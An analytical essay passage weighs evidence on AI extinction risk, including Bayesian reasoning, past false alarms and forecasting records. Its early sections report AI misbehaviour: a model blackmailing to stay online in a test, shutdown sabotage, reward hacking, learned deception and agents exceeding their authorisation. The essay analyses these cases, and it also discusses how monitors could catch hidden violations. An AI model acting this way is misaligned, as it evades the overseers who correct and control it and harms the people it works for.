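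Millions of good results are overwhelming evidence of safety only if each one is an independent test of the question, because only then can their likelihood ratios simply be multiplied. If a dangerous AI would behave well whenever it had no chance of winning, a million polite conversations would repeat the same test without showing how the AI would behave when it could win.

A lack of proof that AI is dangerous is evidence of safety only to the extent that a real danger would be visible by now. The behavior of today's chatbots already refutes the theory that they should be openly murderous. The theory that trouble begins once an AI can win against humans has not been refuted, but only because nobody has been able to test it.

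As with failed scenarios, the evidence has to be able to count against the risk as well as for it. People who discount friendly behaviour by present AI systems can argue that misbehaviour is more informative because companies train against it. But they then have to accept a long record without misbehaviour as some evidence against the risk.

### Blackmail, cheating and resisting shutdown

Yudkowsky and Soares cite evidence from present systems. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, a page in the book's online supplement, they list cases of misbehaviour that they say look just like what the theory of "alien drives" predicts. The cases include an AI that resorted to blackmail in a test, one that regularly cheated on coding tasks, a chatbot that became extremely flattering after an update, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler".

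Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is human behaviour, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was human too. They think the list is better evidence for "human drives" than for alien ones.

S.K. disputes this by citing Grok, which responded to its instructions by playing a robot Hitler. Hardly any human employee would have done that given the same instructions. S.K. also cites the chatbot GPT-4o's strange preoccupation with spirals, which people still struggle to explain. Both are fair examples of odd behaviour, but such behaviour can come from a system that imitates people badly as well as from one with goals of its own.

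The blackmail case shows why the rival explanation matters. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4 had used blackmail to try to stay online in a fictional test. A year later the company said the main cause was training on internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). If so, the model learned the behaviour from human stories, which supports Barnett and colleagues. Because Anthropic did not want the model to learn this, the case also supports the more modest claim that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended.

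Anthropic's explanation is also testable. If it is right, models trained on fewer such stories, or on more stories in which an AI behaves well, should resort to blackmail less often.

The test was designed to produce a striking failure, so it can show that such behaviour is possible but not how common it is. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who said the point of the exercise was to have something vivid to describe to policymakers. Willison also records that in 2025 Anthropic said it knew of no case of this type in real use.

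Resistance to being switched off is a better example of a prediction written down early. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would tend to prevent people from shutting them down, since an AI that is off can't achieve its goals. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, and presented this as something researchers had long predicted.

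Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, looked into it and concluded that the models were mostly confused about what they were supposed to do. They had a task to finish and had also been told about the shutdown, and it wasn't clear which took priority. Confusion and a drive to survive both predict sabotage, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. Clear instructions help distinguish the two explanations, because a confused model should stop resisting once it knows what to do. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when the instructions told them not to. Confusion doesn't explain that result well, but a strong habit of finishing tasks could explain it without any wish to survive.

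Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI gets a high score by cheating. The boat-racing AI did this, and so did the model that cheated on coding tasks. Both sides can cite the coding case as evidence. The trainers rewarded programs that passed the tests, so in one sense they got what they trained for, but they did not get what they wanted. Barnett and colleagues count reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, because it already happens.

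The more useful question is whether learning to cheat leads to other kinds of bad behaviour. If training shapes a system as precisely as Barnett and colleagues suggest, a model that learns to cheat on code should mostly behave well elsewhere. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers reported an experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat also became more likely to deceive people and sabotage work in other tests. A change in the training largely prevented this. The experiment is evidence that training can have wide, unintended effects, and that developers can find and correct them, at least in systems as capable as today's.

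Even if Barnett and colleagues are right that the drives are human, that is not very comforting. A commenter on a repost of their essay argued that a human who became superintelligent would also be dangerous, because people want different things and are often selfish. S.K. makes a similar point about how hard it would have been to stop Germans from supporting the Nazis. Whether a system's motives are alien matters less than whether they conflict with people's interests and whether anyone could stop the system.

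### Agents that went beyond their instructions

Between July and September 2026, AI companies disclosed incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, took unauthorised actions. These incidents are stronger evidence than the blackmail test in one respect, because nobody had written a story to prompt them.

They are very strong evidence that AI systems sometimes go beyond what people have authorized them to do, and that the companies' controls don't always prevent this. They also make Anthropic's 2025 statement much less reassuring.

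Such incidents are much weaker evidence that AI will probably cause human extinction. Judging how weak requires estimating how probable they would be in a future where AI eventually kills everyone and in one where it doesn't.

| Chance of such incidents if AI will cause extinction | Chance of such incidents if it will not | Likelihood ratio | Someone who began at 10% should move to |
|---|---|---|---|
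| 95% | 80% | 1.2 | about 12% |
| 95% | 30% | 3.2 | about 26% |

These numbers are invented too. The first row suits someone who thinks all complicated new software misbehaves, whatever happens later. The second suits someone who thinks a world on course for a good outcome would have its AI agents under control by now. They can agree about every detail of the incidents and still disagree about the second column, so they should argue about that column.

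The incidents also leave several steps of the argument untested. According to a Lawfare review of the book, the claim of extinction depends on three open questions: how hard it is to align an AI with human aims, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The incidents suggest that companies have not solved alignment, but they provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

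On the last question, they partly support Barnett and colleagues, who expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but can't take over. Barnett and colleagues compare such an AI to Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut off but which can't conquer the world. During that period, they argue, people can see problems and fix them. People have now seen some problems, but that doesn't show that the fixes work. Yudkowsky has predicted that companies may well manage to patch chatbots that feed users' delusions, in ways that "push the weirdness further from view". A successful patch therefore does little to show which view is right unless someone also tests it in unfamiliar conditions.

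The number of disclosed incidents is a poor guide to how often agents exceed their authority, because it depends on how hard companies look and how much they choose to reveal. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. An investigator can learn more by checking, in each case, whether the agent was still trying to finish its assigned task or was pursuing some other aim, whether it hid what it was doing, and whether it stopped when told to. An agent that conceals a different goal is much closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares fear than one that takes a forbidden shortcut to finish its work, though the shortcut is also a problem.

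### Predictions to write down now

The two views make some different predictions about what will happen before any catastrophe. The predictions below seem to follow from the two views, although neither side has endorsed this list.

| What people could observe | If Barnett and colleagues are right | If Yudkowsky and Soares are right |
|---|---|---|
| Developers fix a kind of misbehaviour, then put the system in conditions unlike its training | The fix mostly holds | The misbehaviour often returns, perhaps in a new form |
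| Agents become more capable and people give them more power | Serious violations per task become rarer as developers learn from each version | Violations become more serious or better hidden |
| Researchers get better at identifying a system's goals from its internal workings | The goals are close to what the trainers intended | The goals differ from it in ways nobody predicted |

The second row is hard to interpret because fewer visible violations could mean either that the systems are safer or that they are better at hiding. To help tell which, researchers could plant violations and check what share the monitors catch. If the monitors catch nearly all of the planted violations but still find few real ones, that is stronger evidence that the systems are safer, though a system might still hide in ways the researchers did not think to imitate.

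If either side thinks a row misstates its view, it should write down its own version, with a date and a rough probability, before the results come in.

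## What past alarms show

People often dismiss warnings about AI without looking at AI at all, saying that earlier warnings, such as those about overpopulation or global cooling, came to nothing. In 2024 Scott Alexander discussed an argument circulating on Twitter that AI will be safe because people once worried about coffee and it turned out to be safe.

Alexander compares this to saying that because someone once wrongly denied that halibut were fish, AI must be a fish. The coffee story shows that people sometimes worry about harmless things, which everybody knew already. (He adds that coffee isn't even a good example. Kings feared that people would plot revolutions in coffee houses, and he says that people did, before the Glorious Revolution in England and before the French Revolution.)

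He then considers a more charitable reading, that people who mention coffee may want to remind listeners of many other panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people have also taken many dangers too lightly, including tobacco, leaded petrol, the painkiller OxyContin and, in early 2020, COVID-19. We can learn something about AI from the panics only if we know how common they are compared with the neglected dangers.

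Alexander noticed the same fault in an argument he had liked. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful power from atoms, and within about a day Leo Szilard had thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The computer scientist Stuart Russell tells this story to warn against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But experts were right that perpetual motion machines are impossible, so one famous mistake doesn't show how often claims of impossibility fail.

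How someone found the example also matters. Suppose we want to know whether 90% of past warnings were false or only 50% (both numbers are invented). If we pick one warning at random and it was false, that result is 1.8 times as likely in the first case as in the second. If we pick ten at random and all were false, that result is about 357 times as likely. But someone who searches for a false warning will find one in either case, so their example is not evidence for either figure.

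Alexander doubts that anyone could do the full count, and says that insisting on one would rule out over 90% of discussion. That is fair for casual conversation. But someone who says that AI is "probably just another panic" is making a claim about how often warnings are panics, and should be able to give a rough estimate.

### How to count fairly

A fair count of past warnings would take four steps:

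1. Start from a list that people made at the time, such as every warning about a new technology that a newspaper printed in a given year, so that nobody can choose cases by how they ended.
2. Write down how bad each predicted harm was, and compare it only with harms of similar size.
3. Sort the outcomes into harms that happened, harms that people prevented, false alarms and cases that nobody has settled.
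4. Look for harms from the same years that people dismissed or did not foresee.

The count would give the share of warnings that were false and the share of harms that people missed. Both can be high at once, as they were for American tornado warnings around 2011.

At a New York Times conference in December 2024, the investor Sarah Guo said that everything from trains to electricity had been considered the end of the world at some point. Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, checked and found nobody who had credibly predicted the end of the world. She did find Victorian doctors who thought the shaking of trains might drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers who were furious about overhead electric wires. The wires were a real danger and had killed several people, including a repairman whose body hung smouldering in them for most of an hour.

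The Large Hadron Collider is a closer match in severity. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court claiming that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. But the physicists who studied the risk agreed that the collider was safe, whereas AI experts disagree about whether AI is safe. Grey goo is another possible comparison, although the engineer who described it later thought it unlikely to happen by accident.

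Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that none of the past panics she examined is even vaguely like the present concern about AI. She admits that she expected this result, and she searched largely by looking online and questioning a chatbot. Also, if we match cases as strictly as she does and count only warnings in which many experts feared for the survival of humanity, so few cases are left that the record can't support either side.

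The year 2000 problem, or Y2K, shows why the third step is difficult. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so 1900 and 2000 were both stored as 00. People feared that banks, hospitals and power grids would fail, and governments and companies spent billions on repairs. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that Y2K had been a false alarm.

Programmers had been working on the Y2K problem for more than a decade, and they could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Those tests were better evidence about the risk than the quiet start to 2000. Some of the faults programmers missed did harm. In Sheffield, a hospital computer got mothers' ages wrong and gave about 150 pregnant women incorrect results from a test for Down's syndrome.

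On the other hand, Italy and South Korea made much less effort and had few serious problems, which suggests that other countries wasted some of their money. This comparison is also imperfect, because countries with fewer old computers had less to repair, and many of them bought software that foreign companies had already fixed. Y2K was probably a real problem that people mostly prevented, accompanied by some false alarms, such as the fear that nuclear missiles would launch themselves.

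### A review of 88 alleged false alarms

The best-known attempt to check a list of supposed false alarms is *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, in a 2013 European Environment Agency report. Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases in which critics said governments had regulated a health or environmental risk for no good reason. They searched the literature and interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, but most of the cases came from a few books and articles.

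They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the risk and later evidence gave scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. They relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then national reviews, then individual studies.

| What Hansen and Tickner concluded | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The danger was real | 28 | Acid rain |
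| Scientists had not settled the question | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government had regulated it | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| The critics had considered only some of the dangers | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Removing the danger could have created another one | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| A government had acted on a false alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

Only 4 of the 88 cases that critics had listed as false alarms held up as false alarms. This is striking because the critics had presumably picked the best examples they knew. Their list even included damage to the ozone layer.

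But the figure of 4 depends heavily on the definition. It excludes coffee and the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, because no government acted on either. Yet the vaccine scare was certainly a false alarm in the ordinary sense, and it led some British parents not to vaccinate their children. The two tests also put the burden of proof on those who call an alarm false, since a case with disputed evidence is counted as unsettled. If all 32 unsettled cases and all 11 unregulated ones turned out to be false alarms, the total would be 47 out of 88, or 53%. The true figure is surely lower, since the 11 include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

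Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might sort the cases differently. They are less careful when they say that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. That comparison requires drawing both kinds of mistake from the same set of warnings, but they started with alleged false alarms and compared them with missed warnings from an earlier report whose editors had collected such cases. Their review is good evidence that people call many real dangers false alarms, but it does not show what share of all warnings are false.

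The swine flu case also shows that it isn't always foolish to act on an alarm that turns out to be false. In January 1976 a new strain of flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the pandemic never came. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme in December, after reports of 107 cases of a rare nerve disease, six of them fatal. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people.

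Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously an overreaction, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died. But they criticise how officials reached it. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. Two small studies, one on volunteers and one on monkeys, had also suggested the virus was mild.

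### Has anyone cried wolf about AI?

Some critics say that people who worry about AI have already raised false alarms about AI itself. At the same conference, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose said that people were starting to discount the warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world had not ended.

This argument is better than the one about coffee because it concerns the same danger and often the same people. A forecaster who keeps predicting disasters that don't happen deserves less trust, but the failed predictions are only weak evidence that the danger is absent. In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, the villagers learn from the false alarms that the boy is unreliable, but the alarms don't change how many wolves there are, and one eventually comes.

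Hastings-Woodhouse looked for failed predictions of an AI catastrophe by a particular date or from a particular system. None of the accusations she had collected cited one, and nobody produced one when she asked on Twitter.

Some of the replies came close. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with more than 10²³ calculations, arguing that they could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had probably already released such a model for anyone to download. Another respondent said that the protest group StopAI had once claimed that models of this size could cause extinction and later removed the claim from its website, but she could not confirm this.

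She does not count The Future Society's proposal as a failed prediction, because asking for rules is different from predicting disaster without them. She is right, but rules that turn out to be far too strict are still a harm caused by false alarms, and critics can fairly mention them.

Her search has limits. Fewer than 10,000 people saw her request, and many of them shared her views. The search would also miss failed predictions that the same people had made about other technologies. Most importantly, there may be no refuted predictions because few predictions could be refuted. Eliezer Yudkowsky has repeatedly declined to say when he expects a catastrophe. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said in 2023 that AI smarter than people might arrive in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can say he was wrong until 2043.

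Hastings-Woodhouse sets a deadline for her own side. If no AI capable of taking power from humanity has appeared within ten years of her article, by about 2035, she thinks it will be fair to say that the people who warned about it cried wolf.

### Ten harmless releases

How much a run of harmless releases counts against a warning depends on how likely the warning said a disaster was. Suppose companies release ten powerful AI systems and none of them causes a disaster. Here a disaster means something that leaves plenty of people alive to record it, such as a cyberattack that kills thousands. If the chance of disaster is the same for each release, and one release does not affect another, the chance that all ten are harmless is

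(1 − chance of disaster per release)¹⁰.

| Chance of disaster per release | Chance that all ten are harmless |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 2% | 0.82 |
| 10% | 0.35 |
| 50% | 0.001 |

After ten harmless releases, someone who said each release had a 50% chance of causing a disaster was almost certainly wrong. The record is only weak evidence against an estimate of 2%, because at that risk ten harmless releases were by far the most likely result. A listener who began by thinking that 0% and 2% were equally likely to be the right figure should now give 0% a probability of about 55%. If the risk were 2%, it would take about 34 releases for the chance of at least one disaster to reach one in two.

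A 2% chance of disaster per release is not trivial, since it implies an 18% chance of at least one disaster in ten releases. A critic who remembers only that the person who gave this estimate "warned of disaster" will treat them the same as the person who said 50%. When judging past warnings, it therefore helps to know what number, if any, people gave at the time.

The calculation also assumes that every release tests the warning, which is false if the danger begins only once an AI can defeat attempts to stop it.

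Extinction raises a further problem because it leaves nobody to record it. Imagine 1,000 planets that each face a 50% chance of extinction over a century. About 500 survive, and historians on each can truthfully report that all past warnings of extinction were wrong. If the chance had been 1%, historians on about 990 planets could say the same. So anyone alive to check would find that no prophecy of their own extinction had ever come true, however dangerous the past had been.

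Philosophers disagree about whether survivors can learn anything from having survived. Some say they can't, because they could not have observed anything else. Others compare them to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that the marksmen meant to miss. Counting smaller disasters avoids this dispute, because they leave witnesses.

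### How *AI 2027* has done so far

Some people on both sides of the argument about AI have made predictions that others can check. For example, the AI Futures Project included many numerical predictions in *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario. In early 2026 the group compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that the developments it could measure had moved at about 65% of the speed AI 2027 predicted. At that rate, an event the scenario placed 12 months after publication would happen after about 18 months.

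| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| The best AI scores 85% on a well-known coding test by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue reaches a rate of $18 billion | It reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI reached this value by October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | The lead was 0 to 2 months |

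The group also thinks that most of its qualitative predictions came true, including one that AI agents would be impressive in demonstrations but unreliable in practice. It admits that some of these predictions were easy, and that a few described things that were already true when it published them.

People who grade their own forecasts have many chances to be lenient, but the AI Futures Project was strict in one respect. Seven of its 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, which had grown roughly on schedule, so it averaged the results by category. Averaging over individual predictions would have given a more favorable figure of 75%.

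In another case, the group forecast how long a coding task AI systems would be able to complete with 80% reliability, and its grade depends on which version of the forecast is used. Progress was 104% as fast as in the group's forecasting model, but only 66% as fast as on its published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure seems fairer because readers saw the graph.

In *AI 2027*, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of the speed, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow down, which shifts the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

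These results are a reason to take the group's forecasts of AI progress fairly seriously, but to expect things to happen later than it predicts. They provide almost no evidence about whether AI will take over. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong pointed out that it graded test scores and revenue rigorously, but that nobody can yet grade claims about whether a model is aligned.

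Other people who expected fast progress did worse. Elon Musk claimed that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, rates as mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and none did. A single miss at 60% is not much of a failure, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong on 40% of such claims.

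### Can AI forecast better than trained people?

Narayanan and Kapoor made a prediction in the other direction. In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they wrote that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They were especially confident that it would not outperform teams of people or people using simple automated tools. They reasoned that much of what happens in politics is due to chance, and that good human forecasters are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict.

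According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems in all four quarterly contests that Metaculus held between mid-2024 and mid-2025, and in three of them the gap was too large to attribute to luck.

A year later the gap had mostly closed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, against hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reported that AIs also came second and fifth.

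There are reasons to be careful with both results. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' forecasts and so has a stake in the matter, objects in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench's human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says AI is now close to human performance but calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results" than strict head-to-head contests.

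On some ForecastBench questions, entrants can see the current prediction market price, which serves as a forecast. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that as of 11 August no entrant, human or AI, had clearly beaten that price. Dominus allowed for the chance that, among 527 entrants, a few would seem to beat it by luck.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as worded, has not failed. It is about AI outperforming people, so AI drawing level with them does not refute it. The Metaculus Cup covers a wide variety of events, not just geopolitics, and its winner did not have to beat a team of trained people with tools. The results so far also fit their theory, because if people are close to the limit, AI should catch up with them and then stop.

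But a reader should have less confidence in the prediction now than in 2025. People who thought that AI would soon pass the best humans also expected it to catch up, and how fast it caught up fits their view better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, already says that AI equals or beats top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. It adds that AI is probably still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

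A fair test would use only geopolitical questions that nobody can yet answer and compare AI with a team of trained forecasters using simple tools. Both sides would agree beforehand on how large a lead counts as "meaningful". Because Narayanan and Kapoor gave no deadline, a clear win for AI could refute their prediction at any time, but no result could prove it right.

### Can AI persuade better than trained people?

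In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor made "the same prediction" about persuading people to act against their own interest. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) come close to testing this. They compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations.

In the main experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a person or an AI. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time, and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

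The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have written in their place. This did not clearly improve their results. But when the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Normally it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54.

This result goes against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They argued that human slowness doesn't matter in most areas, but it seems to account for most of the AI's advantage in these conversations. The result does not refute the prediction itself, because people lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy in an online chat.

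In the last experiment, which involved real money, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at getting people to donate to Save the Children. Donating does leave the giver poorer. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an earlier study, in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity, was a weak test because people often give to charity of their own accord. They made this objection before the new results came out, so they did not invent it to dismiss them.

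This prediction also stands as worded, though it is narrower than many readers probably assumed. The broader claim that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuasion in general now looks wrong, at least for written conversations. Narayanan and Kapoor also qualified their prediction by saying it was unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limits such as impatience. A critic could fairly ask whether slow typing is one of these.

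Hackenburg and colleagues could adapt their method to test the prediction directly. They might give each participant £20 to keep, then have AI systems and experienced salespeople try to sell them something plainly worth £5. Participants who bought it would have acted against their own interest, and the researchers could refund them afterwards.

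## Putting a probability on a speculative risk

Past alarms don't provide a frequency for a catastrophe that has never happened, so anyone estimating its probability needs another method. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor recognise only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

| Source of the number | What it needs | Where it works |
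|---|---|---|
| Past frequency | Many past cases that came about in much the same way | Car accidents |
| A model | A theory people have good reason to trust, and measurements to put into it | An asteroid's orbit |
| Personal judgement | A forecaster whose record on similar questions people can check | Elections |

Some estimates combine different kinds of evidence. To estimate the risk from asteroids, for example, scientists count small impacts and use data from nuclear tests to work out how big an impact would raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide.

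Narayanan and Kapoor argue that past cases, models and personal judgement all fail as ways to estimate the probability of human extinction through AI. There are no similar past cases. Some researchers have modelled when powerful AI will arrive, for example by assuming that it will need about as many calculations as a human brain. But nobody is sure how many that is, and knowing the number would not help us predict whether people would lose control of the AI. Estimates therefore rest on personal judgement.

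### The 2022 tournament

The most thorough attempt to collect such judgements was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, who gave probabilities for various disasters and tried to change one another's minds. These were their estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

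| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI experts** | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| **Superforecasters** | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are dated, but the debate is still interesting. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely moved either side, although participants could earn money by sharing their best arguments. They think this would be puzzling if people had been carefully weighing evidence about the future, but less so if they had been looking for support for what they already believed. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, when they might soon have been proved wrong.

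An AI expert at the upper quartile and a superforecaster at the lower one differ by a factor of at least 100. That doesn't prove that both are wrong, but it does mean that a reader cannot get a reliable number just by asking someone well informed. (Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people who fear AI are more likely to take up AI research or forecasting, which would push the estimates up.)

### What a track record can't show

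The usual accuracy scores barely penalize forecasters for overestimating a rare event, so those who have been most accurate on other questions may not be the most reliable on speculative risks.

The Brier score, a common measure of forecasting accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower is better. Suppose Ann gives a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is one in a million, and it doesn't happen. Her score is 0.01², or 0.0001. Bob, who said one in a million, scores practically zero. But if Ann also gave 61% to a candidate who won an election, and Bob gave 60%, her score on that question is 0.0079 better than his. That is enough to offset 79 overestimates like her first one, each too high by a factor of 10,000.

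Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true chance of every event, with the chances spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true chance, and the other does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would have the better Brier score. With the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred million. So many forecasts are needed because the two forecasters disagree on only one question in 100, and even then the difference in their scores is tiny.

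Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect such a bias from a track record. That is true of an overall score, but looking only at the events that someone put at 1% is a better test. If 1,000 unrelated events each have a 1% chance, about ten should happen, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 23,000. So a long record on rare events could expose the bias. But nobody has a record of 1,000 events that resemble extinction through AI, and someone who is good at forecasting rare floods may be no good at forecasting extinction.

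They also think the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who says 0% and turns out to be wrong gets an infinite penalty. Someone unsure of the risk therefore has a reason to stay near the top of their range. A high estimate is sometimes justified, though. A person who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1% or one in a million should report about 0.5%. That seems close to the top of the range, but it is the average, which an expected value calculation requires.

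### What has happened since

Of the tournament's 172 questions, 38 had known answers by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both the superforecasters and the experts had underestimated AI progress. On three AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%.

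Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. So the AI results may be partly due to experts' tendency to expect fast progress in their own field, an expectation that happened to be right for AI.

The two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both did much better than members of the public, but no better than a simple rule that current trends would continue. The institute also found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought any of the long-term disasters were. On this evidence, we can't use the short-term results to decide whose extinction estimate to believe. But they do weaken one reason for a low estimate, the belief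 that powerful AI is a very long way off.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. If that happens, the median expert put the chance of it happening by 2050 at 50%. Someone who gave both answers would put the overall chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, so "experts expect it by 2050" would be a misleading summary.

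People can confuse a forecasting question about what a panel will agree on with a question about the world. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *Introducing LEAP*, readers including the blogger titotal pointed out an error in how the institute had framed a question of this type, and the institute revised its report.

The panel may be repeating the mistake of the tournament's forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, also from 2026, reports low median forecasts for AI benchmarks. The institute thinks recent results show that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

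### Does it help to refuse a number?

A product manager at Metaculus, who had previously worked for the institute that ran the tournament, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that people make claims about the future whether or not they use numbers, and that words are vaguer than numbers. One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean one in ten, while another may take it to mean one in a thousand.

Her example is a disagreement about the chance of extinction from AI, which a sceptic puts at one in a million and a worrier at 10%. Both would worry more if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives this a 1% chance and would then raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The worrier gives it an 80% chance and would raise the estimate only to 10.2%. They therefore also disagree about how likely the cyberattack is, and it would raise the sceptic's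 estimate of extinction by a much larger factor.

The sceptic's numbers contradict each other. A 1% chance of later raising the estimate to one in a thousand means that today's estimate should be at least one in 100,000, which is ten times the stated one in a million. We can find this mistake only because the sceptic gave numbers instead of just saying "very unlikely".

She also points to the Russian invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus gave it a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while newspapers were still printing confident articles on both sides. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good argument for using numbers in general, but that question had an answer within months and Russia had invaded Ukraine before, so the example is little evidence of how well the same people could forecast extinction.

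Numbers can mislead as well. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she described herself as an optimist about AI because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is about a thousand times higher than anything they would call optimistic. As they fear, experts sometimes turn vague feelings into precise-looking numbers, which policymakers then turn back into vague feelings. But if Khan had only called the risk "fairly low", nobody would have noticed how much her idea of a low risk differed from theirs.

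Any decision about whether to guard against a risk implies a view of its probability, even if no one states it. We saw earlier that a £1 million precaution against a £200 million harm is worth buying if the chance of the harm is above 0.5%. A council that rejects the precaution because of its cost is acting as if the chance were lower. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA had to launch or wait, and either choice depended on some view of the odds.

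This implicit number is only a limit, and people may have other reasons for their decision. The council, for example, might doubt that the precaution would work. Narayanan and Kapoor have a political reason. They want a government to justify any restriction on people's freedom, and they think a guess can't do that. They don't object to forecasts as research or as a help to companies. But they say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and one reader commented under their essay that it is hard to be confident of that if the forecasts are as unreliable as they say.

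### Multiplying the steps

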